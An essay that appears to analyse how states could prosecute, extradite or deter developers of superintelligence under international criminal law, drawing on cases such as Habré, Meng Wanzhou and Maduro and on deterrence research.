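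A month after the judgment, Senegal and the African Union agreed to create the special court that convicted Habré in 2016. The judgment probably helped, but Senegal had also elected a new president a few months before it. An appeal court upheld Habré's life sentence in 2017, and he died serving it in August 2021. Even with a treaty, a known suspect and a government willing to sue, the victims waited sixteen years for a verdict, long enough for a developer to finish many training runs.

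### Punishing people who make weapons

The idea of punishing individuals for developing a dangerous technology goes back to the start of nuclear diplomacy. On 14 June 1946 Bernard Baruch, the American delegate to the UN Atomic Energy Commission, proposed an international authority to control atomic energy, with penalties for possessing a bomb illegally and for running a dangerous atomic project without the authority's licence. He added that the United Nations could prescribe "individual responsibility and punishment on the principles applied at Nuremberg", but did not say which court would hold the trials.

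Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, presented a draft treaty that called the production of atomic weapons a serious crime against humanity and left each member to punish offenders under its own law. Both governments therefore accepted that individuals should be liable. But they disagreed about inspections and the Security Council veto, and neither plan took effect.

Later arms treaties mostly bound states and left punishment to national law, as MIRI's draft treaty on superintelligence also does. Article VII of the 1993 Chemical Weapons Convention requires each member to criminalise the banned activities on its territory, and by its own nationals anywhere. Meselson and Robinson (2003), in *A Draft Convention to Prohibit Biological and Chemical Weapons*, identified a gap in this approach. A foreigner might order the production of biological weapons in his own country, which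 does nothing about it, and then travel abroad. Neither the chemical treaty nor the 1972 biological weapons treaty requires the country he visits to be able to try him, and neither contains rules on extradition. The same gap would protect the chief engineer in the earlier example.

Meselson, a Harvard biologist, and Robinson, a chemical weapons expert at Sussex, ran a joint research programme that had been working on a remedy since 1996. It produced a draft convention on preventing and punishing the crime of developing, producing, stockpiling or using biological or chemical weapons. The convention would cover anyone who knowingly did, ordered or assisted any of these things. The accused could not plead that they had acted as an official, under orders or in accordance with national law, but could plead a reasonable belief that the work was not prohibited.

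The draft requires broader jurisdiction over use than over development. Members would have to claim jurisdiction over anyone who intentionally used such a weapon, wherever it happened and whoever the victims were. If a foreigner had only developed one abroad, a member with no other link to the case would have to claim jurisdiction only if he was on its territory. It would then have to extradite him or submit the case to its prosecutors "without exception whatsoever". *The CBW Conventions Bulletin* (Harvard Sussex Program, 1998) explained that each state would decide its own sentences.

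Meselson and Robinson expected that offenders would "be regarded as hostes humani generis", or enemies of all humanity. The draft never uses the phrase and does not need it, because its authority would come from the members' consent.

The Netherlands presented the proposal to a legal working group of the European Union in January 2002, and that November the British government said it was ready to see the idea taken forward. But no group of governments took the necessary next step of sponsoring the text at the UN General Assembly or calling a conference.

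Several things probably worked against the draft. By 2001 there were signs of interest in a narrower crime, limited to using biological weapons with "lethal intent". *CBW Criminalisation and Universal Jurisdiction* (2001), an article on the website of the OPCW, which oversees the chemical weapons ban, objected that this limit would legitimise supposedly non-lethal weapons. President George W. Bush preferred national criminal laws with strong extradition rules. The draft would also have exposed governments' own scientists to arrest abroad if another country decided that their defensive research was really a weapons programme.

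States have accepted a similar obligation for nuclear terrorism. A 2005 UN convention makes it a crime to build or possess a nuclear device with intent to cause death, serious injury or major damage, and requires members to prosecute or extradite suspects. It applies before anyone is hurt. But it excludes the activities of states' armed forces, and an AI treaty with the same intent requirement would exclude nearly every developer. Governments would find it much harder to agree to a treaty that also covered reckless development or their own projects.

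### Suspects from states outside the treaty

Developers would have good reason to work in a country that had not joined an AI treaty. In two terrorism cases, American courts have considered how far prosecute-or-extradite treaties reach.

In June 1985 a Lebanese man, Fawaz Yunis, and four accomplices hijacked a Jordanian airliner in Beirut with two Americans among its passengers. The FBI later lured Yunis onto a yacht in the Mediterranean and arrested him in international waters, and an American jury convicted him of hijacking and hostage-taking. Lebanon had joined the hijacking convention but not the 1979 treaty against hostage-taking. In *United States v. Yunis* (1991) the appeals court upheld both convictions. It thought hijacking might well be a universal crime in any case. On hostage-taking, it said its duty was to apply the statute Congress had passed, regardless of customary international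 law.

*United States v. Yunis* therefore shows that an American court will try a national of a state outside the treaty if Congress directs it to, but not that other governments must accept the trial. The United States also had a link to the crime because some of the passengers were American. A country would have no such link if a developer were only passing through its airport.

*United States v. Yousef* (2003) is more helpful to the defence. In 1994 Ramzi Yousef planted a bomb on a Philippine airliner to test a plan to blow up a dozen American aircraft. The bomb killed a Japanese passenger. The trial judge had relied partly on universal jurisdiction, but the appeals court held that it did not cover terrorism. The court upheld the conviction because the United States had joined a 1971 treaty on aircraft sabotage and because the plot threatened American interests. The court considered the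 duty to prosecute or extradite under such a treaty to be different from universal jurisdiction, because the duty is an agreement that binds only the treaty's members.

Article 34 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties supports that distinction, since it says that a treaty creates no obligations for a state that has not consented to it. Defenders of wider jurisdiction answer that a trial places no obligation on the defendant's government. A French tourist in Tokyo has to obey Japanese law, although France never agreed to it. But Japanese law applies to the tourist because he is in Japan. If two states each lack jurisdiction over a foreigner's conduct in a third, they can hardly create it by signing a treaty with each other.

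The argument for a trial is much stronger if the state where the crime took place has joined the treaty. That state could have tried the offender itself, whatever his nationality, and it can agree to let another member state do so. The United States rejects similar reasoning when the International Criminal Court uses it to claim jurisdiction over Americans. However, American courts tried Yunis for hostage-taking even though his own country had not joined the treaty against hostage-taking.

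### A Security Council resolution

The UN Security Council can impose duties on every UN member, including those that refuse to sign a treaty. It did so in April 2004 with Resolution 1540, after investigators exposed the network through which the Pakistani scientist A. Q. Khan had sold nuclear technology. The resolution requires all states to adopt and enforce laws that prohibit non-state actors from making, acquiring, possessing or developing nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, or helping others to do so.

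A similar resolution on superintelligence could bind a country that stayed outside a treaty to attract developers. But Resolution 1540 leaves the details of the offence and its penalties to each state, and does not require states to try foreigners for work done abroad. It also defines a non-state actor as a person or body acting without a state's lawful authority. That definition would cover a hidden group but not a government laboratory, and it might not cover a company with a government licence.

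Some governments, including India's, objected in 2004 that fifteen Security Council members were making law for everyone else. They would have more reason to object to a resolution on AI, since the United States and China could use their vetoes to exempt themselves. The Council could impose a ban only if both countries wanted one. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) assumes that they might, and proposes a coalition led by the two. It estimates that without enforcement elsewhere, the next developer would catch up in a couple of years. Once such a coalition existed, a resolution would be a reasonable way to bring in the last few countries.

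### The planned convention on crimes against humanity

Governments are preparing a treaty on crimes against humanity that would include a duty to prosecute or extradite. These crimes have never had a comprehensive treaty of their own. The starting point is the International Law Commission's *Crimes against Humanity* (2019), a set of draft articles that take their definition of the crimes from the Rome Statute. Each member state would have to make these acts crimes under its own law and be able to try any suspect found on its territory.

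The convention would not cover the engineer, because its definition of crimes against humanity still requires an attack on civilians. MIRI's note suggested extending that crime to people who deliberately pursue superintelligence, and this convention would have been an obvious place to try it. Governments had until 30 April 2026 to propose amendments. Raman (2026) reports in *Widening the Crime, Narrowing the Machinery* that 62 states and other entities filed 64 documents. The new acts she describes include forced marriage, the slave trade and starvation, but none involve AI. The United Nations' *Proposals for amendments* page lists China among the contributors but not the United States.

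Raman found that governments proposed many new crimes but said little about enforcement. Only Portugal and the Nordic countries drafted provisions for a body to monitor members. She explains that a new crime gives a state's own prosecutors more power, whereas a monitoring body would make the state accountable to others. If she is right, governments might more readily accept a duty to punish AI developers than the inspectors needed to find them. She cautions, though, that about two thirds of UN members submitted nothing.

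Some proposals would affect jurisdiction directly. China wants the text to say that it authorises no state to exercise jurisdiction in another's territory. If this means only a ban on foreign police operations, it repeats the rule from the *Lotus* case and would not prevent a state from arresting a suspect at its own airport. Egypt proposes the wording "national jurisdiction may not be exercised beyond the borders of the State", which, read literally, could stop a court from trying anyone for acts abroad. Just Security's *The Crimes Against Humanity Treaty Advances with First Preparatory Committee* (2026) reported that some states at the first preparatory session in January 2026 also wanted a ranking of the countries that could claim a case.

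Wetzel (2026), in *In Ergänzung zu Rom*, dates the project to 2008, when a group of academics and other experts began it, and reports that more than 80 states spoke when a UN committee debated it in October. A second preparatory session will follow in April 2027. The United Nations' *Sixth Committee (Legal)* page lists three weeks of negotiations in 2028 and three more in 2029, when the conference is due to finish. If the conference finishes on schedule, agreeing the treaty will have taken 21 years, even though almost everyone already condemns the crimes it covers. States will then still have to ratify it.

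### What a superintelligence treaty would need

An AI treaty would first have to define an offence that every member would write into its own law. MIRI's *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* would treat anyone who exceeded its limits without permission as trying to create superintelligence. That presumption may be acceptable in a dispute between governments, but a criminal court should not presume what a defendant intended. The treaty could avoid the problem by making it a crime to knowingly direct or fund an unauthorised training run above the limit, whatever the purpose.

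MIRI's draft would let the head of a new international agency change the thresholds immediately in an emergency, for up to thirty days without further approval, so a run that was legal one day could be a crime the next. Members would have to publish each change before punishing anyone for ignoring it. The treaty could also borrow the defence of reasonable belief from the Harvard Sussex draft.

Members would then need jurisdiction over work on their territory, work by their nationals anywhere, and any suspect they found and did not extradite. The treaty could be the legal basis for extradition between members that had no other agreement. Because all members would have the same offence, a suspect could not object that the work was legal in the country holding her. The treaty should also stop governments from refusing extradition on the ground that the crime was political, but let them refuse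 if the request was a pretext for persecution. The International Law Commission's draft has both rules.

Government orders should be no defence, since some of the most dangerous projects might belong to states. Excluding this defence would not necessarily remove the immunity that serving heads of state and foreign ministers have in foreign courts. For companies, the treaty could follow the Commission's draft, under which members would make them liable under criminal, civil or administrative law where their legal systems allow it.

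Habré's case suggests two more clauses. One would set deadlines for starting an inquiry and for submitting the case for prosecution, because the Torture Convention sets no deadline for submitting it and Senegal took advantage of that. The other would let any member take a dispute to the International Court of Justice, with no right to opt out. The court heard Belgium's case against Senegal under the Torture Convention's disputes clause, which both states had accepted. The Commission's draft on crimes against humanity lets states opt out. A group of nine led by Belgium wants to remove that right, but Israel argues that compulsory jurisdiction would discourage states from joining.

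### The engineer in transit

Suppose states B and D join a treaty with these clauses. The engineer's own state, C, stays out, and so does A, where her company is registered. She directs a training run in B far above the limit, then leaves and changes planes in D.

B would have to warn D quickly, since she might be there for only two hours. D's police could then detain her, and D would have to notify B and C and begin an inquiry. If B asked for her extradition, D could fulfil its duty by sending her there. This would usually make sense, because the data centre, its records and most of the witnesses are in B. If B did not ask, D would have to submit the case to its own prosecutors, who would need B's help with evidence and could drop the case if they had too little. The duty would apply only if the treaty had been in force for D when the run took place.

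C would probably protest, but the treaty would give D a much better answer. The table shows how that answer depends on which states have joined.

| Members of the treaty | Must D extradite her or submit the case? | D's answer if another state objects to a trial in D |
|---|---|---|
| B, C and D | Yes | Her own state and the state where she worked both agreed to such trials |
| B and D | Yes | She worked in B, which agreed to such trials |
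| C and D | Yes | She is a national of C, which agreed to such trials |
| D and other states, but not B or C | Yes, under the treaty's wording | Weak, because neither state with a close link agreed |
| B and C, but not D | No | D could not rely on the treaty |

Unless A also joined the treaty, it would have no duty to punish the company. And as long as C stayed out, the engineer could avoid the treaty by taking a direct flight home.

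## Could a state arrest and try a developer from abroad?

If the engineer flew straight home, state B could still charge her under its own law and ask state C to hand her over. Governments handle most cross-border crime this way, and it doesn't require universal jurisdiction. A state can fairly easily write a criminal law that covers work abroad, but it is much harder to get hold of a suspect whose own government approves of what she did.

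### Laws that reach abroad

A country that banned superintelligence development could apply the ban to its citizens abroad. The United States did this with torture, and in 2008 a jury in Miami convicted Chuckie Taylor, the American-born son of a former Liberian president, of torturing people in Liberia. A similar AI law would bar an American engineer from moving abroad to continue the same work, but it would not cover the engineer's foreign colleagues there.

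To charge foreign developers, prosecutors would look for some effect at home. The easiest to use would be something concrete, such as a payment through a New York bank or the theft of an American company's model. Failing that, they could rely on the protective principle. Other governments might accept its use against a hostile military project, but probably not against a company that only wanted to sell a product.

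American law on nuclear weapons combines several of these grounds. Section 2122 of title 42 of the US Code forbids anyone "inside or outside of the United States" to knowingly take part in developing an atomic weapon. Congress added that phrase in 2004. A suspect can be guilty even if the bomb is never finished. The section covers Americans who work abroad, offences against Americans abroad or against US government property, and anyone who aids or conspires with a person already covered. It also covers any offence that affects American foreign commerce. Read literally, that condition might apply to a physicist in a French weapons laboratory, though American prosecutors do not appear to have charged one.

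Violating section 2122 carries a sentence of 25 years to life and a fine of up to $2 million, according to the penalty provision on GovInfo. Someone who uses the weapon or threatens to use it faces at least 30 years, and life is mandatory if anyone dies. Until 2004 the usual maximum was ten years. The American AI bill's sponsors compare it to section 2122, but the bill's 20-year maximum is lower than that section's minimum.

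It does match the maximum under the law against aiding a foreign terrorist power's weapons programme, reproduced in OpenJurist's *18 USC 832*. "Foreign terrorist power" covers only terrorist organisations and state sponsors of terrorism that the US government has designated, according to FindLaw's *18 U.S.C. § 832*. Congress could pass an AI law on the same pattern, but that law would not cover a project in a friendly country, where a loss of control would be just as dangerous.

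Section 831, the US law on nuclear materials, would be the most useful model for arresting a foreigner at an airport. According to the text on GovInfo, it applies if the suspect "is found in the United States" afterwards, even if the offence took place entirely abroad. Congress passed it in 1982 to carry out a treaty on protecting nuclear material, and it exempts the official activities of a state's military forces. In January 2025 Takeshi Ebisawa, whom prosecutors called a leader of the Japanese yakuza, pleaded guilty in New York to conspiring to traffic nuclear material out of Myanmar.

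Congress could copy any of these clauses into an AI ban, but other governments would have less reason to cooperate than they do in nuclear cases. Few object when the United States prosecutes an illegal bomb-maker, because almost all of them have joined the 1968 treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons, and they have made no such promise about superintelligence.

### The stages of an extradition request

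States usually cooperate through extradition. The United States extradites people only under a treaty, with rare exceptions, and has treaties with more than a hundred countries. Some states, such as Germany, can extradite without a treaty if the requesting government promises to do the same in return. In an emergency, the police can arrest a suspect before receiving the full paperwork, which typically has to arrive within about two months.

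A court then checks for dual criminality, meaning that the conduct must be a crime in both countries. The United States charged Ian Norris, a former chief executive of the British company Morgan Crucible, with fixing prices. In 2008 the House of Lords refused to extradite him on that charge, because price-fixing had not in itself been a crime in Britain at the time. But the Americans had also accused him of obstructing their investigation, which would have been a crime in Britain too. Britain extradited him for that in 2010, and an American court sentenced him to 18 months in prison. Similarly, the courts of a country with no AI ban could not extradite a developer for building superintelligence, but they might extradite her for destroying evidence or deceiving investors.

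Countries require different amounts of evidence for extradition. Canada requires enough to justify a trial there, while Britain does not require this of the United States. An extradition judge does not decide guilt, so the dispute among experts over whether a system was superintelligent would mostly be left for the trial. Prosecutors would still have to connect the suspect to the training run, and most of the records would probably be in the country protecting her.

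Many extradition treaties also exclude political offences, such as treason and spying, and sometimes violence committed during an uprising. Building an AI system for profit would not qualify. The director of a government laboratory could argue more plausibly that her offence was political, especially if she was charged with endangering another state's security. Newer laws tend instead to block extradition when the requesting government wants to punish someone for her opinions or nationality.

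Human rights law can block a request that satisfies all these conditions. In *Soering v. United Kingdom* (1989), the European Court of Human Rights ruled that Britain could not send a young German to Virginia to face years on death row. Britain extradited him only after the Americans promised he would not face the death penalty. In *Liu v. Poland* (2022), the same court stopped the extradition of a Taiwanese man to China on fraud charges because ill-treatment in Chinese prisons was so widespread. That judgment would make it very difficult for any of the court's 46 member states to send a developer to China.

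Several countries, including China, Brazil and Russia, refuse to extradite their own citizens at all. France and Germany generally refuse too, except to other members of the European Union. A country that refuses may offer to try the suspect itself, but it cannot if her work is legal there. Britain and the United States do extradite their citizens.

If the courts allow the extradition, a minister usually makes the final decision. In the United States this is the secretary of state, and in Canada it is the justice minister. The minister can refuse for reasons that no court would consider, including fear of retaliation. After surrender, the requesting country may normally try the suspect only for the offences that the other country approved. If a developer were extradited for fraud, prosecutors could not then add a charge of building superintelligence without the other country's consent.

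Between the United States and China, a request would fail in several places at once.

| Stage | The US asks China for a Chinese developer | China asks the US for an American developer |
|---|---|---|
| Treaty | None, but Chinese law allows surrender on a promise of reciprocity | None, and American law almost always requires one |
| Crime in both countries | No ban on superintelligence in either | No ban on superintelligence in either |
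| Nationality | Chinese law forbids surrendering citizens | No general bar on surrendering citizens |
| Final decision | China's central government | The US secretary of state |

If both countries banned superintelligence, they would remove only the obstacle in the second row. American prosecutors would still have to wait for a Chinese suspect to visit a third country that had an extradition treaty with the United States.

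### The arrest of Meng Wanzhou

On 1 December 2018 Canadian police arrested Meng Wanzhou at Vancouver airport at the request of the United States. She was the chief financial officer of the technology firm Huawei, one of China's most important companies, and the daughter of its founder. Like the engineer in the earlier example, she was changing planes, on her way from Hong Kong to Mexico.

American prosecutors charged Meng Wanzhou with fraud over a meeting in a Hong Kong restaurant in August 2013. They alleged that she had misled an HSBC executive about Huawei's control of Skycom, which did business in Iran. HSBC cleared Skycom's dollar payments through the United States, so her assurances put the bank at risk of breaking American sanctions. The meeting was in China, between a Chinese citizen and an executive of a British bank, so the case's link to the United States was the dollar payments.

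Her lawyers argued that there was no dual criminality. Canada no longer had comparable sanctions on Iran, so a bank that made the same payments there would have broken no law and lost nothing. Heather Holmes, a senior judge in British Columbia, rejected the argument in May 2020. She held that the essence of the accusation was lying to a bank in a way that put it at risk, which Canada treats as fraud. She could consider American sanctions as background that explained the risk to HSBC.

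The ruling would help a prosecutor who accused an AI executive of deceiving a lender or a chip supplier about a secret training run. A judge in a country with no ban could consider the foreign ban when deciding whether the deception had exposed the supplier to a loss. But if the executive had told everyone what she was building, there would be no fraud, and the foreign ban could not make her work a crime in that country.

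Nine days after Meng's arrest, China detained two Canadians, the former diplomat Michael Kovrig and the businessman Michael Spavor, and later accused them of spying. Chinese officials denied any connection to Meng's arrest. During her case, Meng was on bail in Vancouver, wearing an ankle monitor, while Kovrig and Spavor were in prison. In August 2021 a Chinese court sentenced Spavor to eleven years.

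The case never went to trial. On 24 September 2021 Meng accepted an agreement in which the US Justice Department postponed the prosecution and promised to drop it if she kept its terms. She admitted making untrue statements to HSBC but pleaded not guilty. The United States withdrew its extradition request before Holmes had ruled on it, and Meng flew home. China released Kovrig and Spavor the same day. A US judge dismissed the charges in December 2022.

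Canada did what its extradition treaty required when it arrested the Huawei executive Meng Wanzhou, and it suffered most of the consequences, although the prosecution was American. A small country asked to arrest the head of a Chinese AI company would remember this, as would a country that China asked to arrest an American. The legal process also took nearly three years, which gave politicians time to bargain. Within days of the arrest, President Trump said he might intervene if it helped him get a trade deal with China, and Meng's lawyers later used this to argue that the case was an abuse of process.

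Protection by a great power does not always prevent extradition. Belgium arrested Xu Yanjun, a Chinese intelligence officer who was seeking American aircraft engine technology, in April 2018 and sent him to the United States that October despite China's protests. An American court sentenced him to 20 years in prison, but the United States returned him to China in a prisoner exchange in 2024.

### Immunity for the head of a state project

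A developer who works for a government may claim immunity from foreign courts. The International Court of Justice's main ruling on this immunity is the *Arrest Warrant* case of 2002. Two years earlier, a Belgian judge had issued a warrant for Abdulaye Yerodia Ndombasi, the foreign minister of the Democratic Republic of the Congo. The judge accused him of inciting people to kill Tutsis in speeches he gave in 1998, and relied on a broad universal jurisdiction law that Belgium later repealed.

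The court held by thirteen votes to three that Belgium had violated the minister's immunity just by issuing the warrant and circulating it abroad. The judges reasoned that a foreign minister has to travel for his country and cannot do so freely if any state he visits may arrest him. They found no exception for war crimes or crimes against humanity. Serving heads of state and government have the same protection.

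Despite this immunity, a minister's own country can try him or let another country do so, and some international courts can try him even in office. After he leaves office, foreign courts may try him for things he did before or after his term, or in a private capacity during it. The judges did not decide whether Belgium could use universal jurisdiction, because the Congo had dropped that objection. Those who discussed the question in separate opinions disagreed with each other.

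A president who ran a superintelligence project would be immune abroad while in office, but the scientist in charge of the laboratory would not have that protection. She would have to rely on the narrower immunity for official acts, which also covers junior officials and continues after they leave their jobs. Transnational Litigation Blog's *Is Nicolás Maduro Immune from Prosecution in U.S. Courts?* argues that drug trafficking is not an official act, even if a president abuses his office to do it. But building an AI system in a state laboratory, on the government's orders and with its money, is clearly an official act, so her claim to immunity would be strong.

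In a 2022 draft, the International Law Commission proposed denying state officials immunity for official acts when they are accused of genocide, crimes against humanity, war crimes, apartheid, torture or enforced disappearance. Building superintelligence is not on that list, and some governments dispute even the list as it stands.

A treaty could remove the immunity, but it should do so expressly. In 1999, after Pinochet's arrest in London, the House of Lords held that he was not immune for torture committed after the countries involved had accepted the Torture Convention. Several judges reasoned that the convention defines torture as something officials do or allow, so it would achieve little if officials kept their immunity. That reasoning would not carry over to a superintelligence treaty, which would still apply to thousands of private developers if government scientists were immune.

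A private executive has no immunity, and a government cannot always provide it by giving him a title. In 2020 Cape Verde arrested the Colombian businessman Alex Saab when his plane stopped to refuel, and later extradited him to the United States. Venezuela insisted he was its special envoy to Iran. An American judge rejected his claim to diplomatic immunity in 2022, partly because the United States did not recognise the Venezuelan government that had appointed him.

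### Capture without consent

Governments have sometimes seized suspects they could not get by extradition. The leading American judgment on such seizures came from the abduction of Humberto Álvarez Machaín, a Mexican doctor. The US Drug Enforcement Administration believed that he had kept one of its agents alive in 1985 so that a drug gang could continue torturing him. In 1990, Mexicans paid by the agency seized Álvarez Machaín at his office in Guadalajara and flew him to Texas.

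In 1992 the US Supreme Court allowed his trial by six votes to three, because it found nothing in the extradition treaty with Mexico that prohibited abduction. The dissenting judges argued that the treaty's detailed procedures would make no sense if either country could ignore them and kidnap people. The trial judge acquitted the doctor that December for lack of evidence. In 1994 the two countries signed a treaty against such abductions, but it never came into force.

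The ruling extended an American doctrine that courts can try a defendant however he was brought before them, as long as the trial is fair. The doctrine began with the case of a man whom an agent had kidnapped in Peru in the 1880s. Courts elsewhere are divided. The House of Lords held in 1993 that English judges could stop a prosecution if the authorities had deliberately bypassed extradition, so a British court might refuse to try a developer whom British agents had kidnapped. Transnational Litigation Blog doubts that the courts that have refused to hold such trials believed international law required them to refuse.

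The United States went much further on 3 January 2026, when its forces captured the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro, and his wife, Cilia Flores, at their home in Caracas. ABC News' *Maduro and wife seek to end drug charges case on immunity grounds* (2026) reports that the Trump administration called the raid a "surgical law enforcement operation", while Maduro called it a kidnapping. According to Lawfare, American forces cut the region's power supply and used armed drones and half a dozen squadrons of fighters and bombers.

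Defenders of the raid can cite a 1989 legal opinion by William Barr, later Trump's attorney general, who concluded that the UN Charter does not bar the United States from "forcible abductions" abroad. Barr wrote it a few months before American troops invaded Panama and captured its ruler, Manuel Noriega. Fortune (2026) reported that the opinion would probably feature in the prosecution of Maduro. But it mainly concerned what a president may order under American law, and other countries have no reason to accept its reading of the Charter. EJIL: Talk!'s *Which Immunity for Nicolás Maduro?* calls the raid a plain breach of the ban on force between states. Transnational Litigation Blog also describes the capture as illegal, although it argues that an American court may try Maduro.

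Maduro pleaded not guilty to drug and weapons charges two days later and told the judge "I am still president", as Just Security's *Head of State Immunity and Maduro on Trial* recounts. His lawyers want the court to dismiss the case because he was a serving head of state. Prosecutors answer that the United States has not recognised him as president since 2019. They add that Venezuela has not claimed immunity for him, according to La Prensa's *Estados Unidos rechaza la inmunidad de Maduro* (2026).

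France's highest court rejected the argument from recognition in July 2025, when it cancelled a warrant for Bashar al-Assad, who had been president of Syria when French judges issued it. Justice in Conflict's *To Prosecute or Not to Prosecute* (2026) explains the court's concern that any state could otherwise choose which foreign leaders to prosecute. Transnational Litigation Blog distinguishes Maduro's case because more than 50 countries had refused to recognise him, and adds that he is certainly not president now. That last point is weak because he lost power when American soldiers seized him. If capture could end a leader's immunity, a state could prosecute any leader it managed to seize.

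The American government has treated his successor differently. In July 2026 it asked a Florida court to grant immunity to Delcy Rodríguez, Venezuela's acting president, whom three Americans were suing over alleged torture (Briceño 2026, *Why the Trump administration wants to grant immunity to Venezuelan acting President*). Transnational Litigation Blog warns that if judges must follow the government's view on immunity in criminal cases, the prosecuting side also decides whether the defendant is immune.

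In October prosecutors added torture charges against Maduro, according to NPR's *New U.S. indictment charges former Venezuelan President Nicolás Maduro with torture* (2026). The American torture statute applies to foreigners who tortured people abroad if they are present in the United States, and Maduro is there only because American forces brought him. Torture in a state prison is harder to portray as a private act than cocaine smuggling is, so prosecutors may need the reasoning that defeated Pinochet's claim of immunity for official acts.

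Dodge (2026), in *U.S. Government Responds to Maduro's Immunity Arguments*, thinks that Maduro's immunity motion will be hard to win. Torres (2026), in *New York Prosecutors Strengthen Case Against Nicolás Maduro and Cilia Flores*, reports that a hearing on the motion is due on 17 December and that the trial should begin on 14 June 2027 if he loses.

If Congress banned superintelligence and made the ban apply abroad, an American court could probably try a foreign developer whom American agents had seized. But a raid on a laboratory near Beijing would be more dangerous than one in Venezuela, a weak state without nuclear weapons, because it could start a war between nuclear powers. China could also pass its own law against American AI projects and claim the same right to seize the people who ran them. And a government frightened enough to send troops into another country would probably rather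 destroy the data centre than arrest its chief engineer, because her colleagues could continue the work without her.

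## Would the threat of prosecution stop developers?

A government that would never send soldiers to seize a foreign developer might still hope that the threat of prosecution would make her stop. Criminal law works mostly by deterring people who are considering a crime. Whether it would deter AI developers depends less on the length of the sentence than on how likely they think they are to receive one.

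### Certainty and severity

In the basic economic model of deterrence, a person breaks the law if the gain is worth more to her than the expected penalty, which is the chance of punishment multiplied by its severity. Durlauf and Nagin write this product as *pL*, where *p* is the probability of punishment and *L* is the length of the sentence.

Suppose, for illustration, that a developer faces a 1 per cent chance of 20 years in prison, the maximum in the American bill. Her expected penalty is 0.01 × 20 = 0.2 years, or about ten weeks. A 50 per cent chance of two years gives 0.5 × 2 = 1 year, five times as much. With a 1 per cent chance of punishment, the sentence would have to be 100 years to give the same expected penalty.

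Criminologists doubt the model's implication that a 1 per cent chance of 100 years in prison deters as well as a 50 per cent chance of two. *Deterrence*, Nagin's review of the research, concludes that the likelihood of arrest deters people more than the severity of the punishment. When prosecutors in Richmond, Virginia, began seeking much longer federal sentences for felons who used guns, researchers found no apparent effect on gun homicides. In Florida, penalties rise sharply when offenders turn 18, but offending hardly changes. California's "three strikes" law did have an effect. People who risked 25 years or more for a third serious offence had arrest rates about 20 per cent lower than a similar group, though the cost of the extra imprisonment probably far exceeded the benefit.

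A short prison sentence can deter well if it is nearly certain. In one randomised trial, people who owed court fines paid them when they faced imminent jail, even for a short time. Severity still matters to some extent. Coefficient Giving, a grant-maker, describes an Italian clemency that released prisoners early but added the unserved time to any new sentence if they committed another serious crime within five years. Economists who studied it found that the threat of extra time was a strong deterrent. According to *Getting Deterrence Right* (Cambridge University Press, 2025), most researchers have overlooked how certainty, severity and speed interact. A twenty-year sentence might frighten a developer who expected inspectors next month but not one who expected never to be inspected.

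Most of this research concerns street crime, and AI executives have more to lose than most street criminals, but the evidence on companies points in a similar direction. *What Works?* (Schell-Busey et al., 2016) combined the results of 58 studies of corporate crime. Neither new laws nor punishments had a significant deterrent effect on their own. Regulation had some effect on companies, but only combinations of measures deterred consistently. A ban on superintelligence would therefore probably need inspectors and licences as well as prison sentences.

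### Does the International Criminal Court deter atrocities?

Nobody has yet threatened AI developers with an international trial, so the closest evidence comes from the International Criminal Court (ICC). In *Can the International Criminal Court Deter Atrocity?*, Jo and Simmons (2016) studied the years 1989 to 2011, covering 264 rebel groups and 101 states that had experienced a civil war since 1945. They counted the civilians each side killed on purpose, and controlled for factors such as democracy and whether a war was under way.

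Jo and Simmons estimated that governments that had joined the International Criminal Court killed about 47 per cent fewer civilians than governments that had not. Governments also killed fewer people after the Court's prosecutor had opened more investigations and obtained more warrants. Membership made more difference in countries that received a lot of foreign aid. They call this "social deterrence", meaning that leaders fear the reactions of donors and their own citizens as well as a trial.

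The main weakness of the study is that governments choose whether to join the Court, and those already giving up violence may have been more likely to do so. Jo and Simmons compared members with similar non-members and got similar results, but they accept that this cannot rule out differences they did not measure. Their findings on rebels are less certain. In a correction under the same title, Jo and Simmons (2017) reported that they had counted some rebel groups twice. After they fixed the error, the effect of the Court's actions on rebels was only marginally significant, and rebels may have killed more civilians in countries that had joined.

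Later research partly supports them. *International Punishment, Expression, and Atrocity Prevention* (Dancy, 2024) covered all countries from 1989 to 2020, except Rwanda in the year of its genocide. An ICC investigation was associated with about 370 fewer civilian deaths a year in the country investigated, though ICC membership alone made no clear difference. That figure probably overstates the deterrent effect, because prosecutors tend to arrive after the worst violence, which might have died down anyway. Dancy found no sign that investigations or trials in one country deterred killers elsewhere. Longer total sentences were associated with fewer deaths worldwide, and he suggests that punishment teaches people what is wrong. But in the same analysis, more trials were associated with more deaths. Trials and sentences accumulate together over time, so their effects are hard to separate.

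*Effective Threat, Ineffective Action* (Alleyne and Morales-Arilla, 2026), which examines killings by Venezuela's security forces, may be the most useful study for AI. In September 2018 six states asked the Court's prosecutor to investigate the country. Killings by national forces, which the president commands, then fell by about 11 a week, or 32 per cent, while killings by local forces did not clearly change. In December 2020 the prosecutor concluded that crimes against humanity had probably taken place, but killings by national forces did not fall. Alleyne and Morales-Arilla argue that the threat worked while the government could still avoid prosecution by behaving better, and that its leaders had no reason to hold back once they believed that only staying in power would save them. The study covers two events in one country, and Venezuelan politics changed a great deal between them, but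 the explanation is plausible.

Other researchers have found harmful side effects. In Just Security's *International Criminal Court Intervention in Civil Wars* (2025), the political scientist Alyssa Prorok writes that the Court seems to reduce atrocities but can prolong wars when leaders do not expect punishment at home. In 2008, the Ugandan rebel Joseph Kony stayed away from the signing of a peace agreement because he feared arrest. Kim (2026), in *The Double Bind of International Justice*, studied rebels with bases abroad. When they risked prosecution in the country that sheltered them and not at home, wars ended sooner, but the rebels first killed more civilians to strengthen their position in peace talks.

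### Acting before a catastrophe

A developer has little reason to fear a trial that could take place only after a catastrophe. If her system killed everyone, there would be no court left, and if it gave her company overwhelming power, no court could enforce a judgment against it. To deter her, prosecution has to be possible earlier, while she is still buying chips, hiring staff and training models.

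These preparations are fairly easy to detect, at least for now. Scher and colleagues note that training a leading model takes thousands of expensive, specialised chips. Their proposed agreement would forbid anyone to keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, outside monitored sites. Investigators could look for hidden chips through sales records, electricity use and informants. In the basic model, easier detection raises *p*. Two years in prison for running an unregistered data centre could deter more people than a life sentence for building superintelligence, because the second offence is much harder to define and prove.

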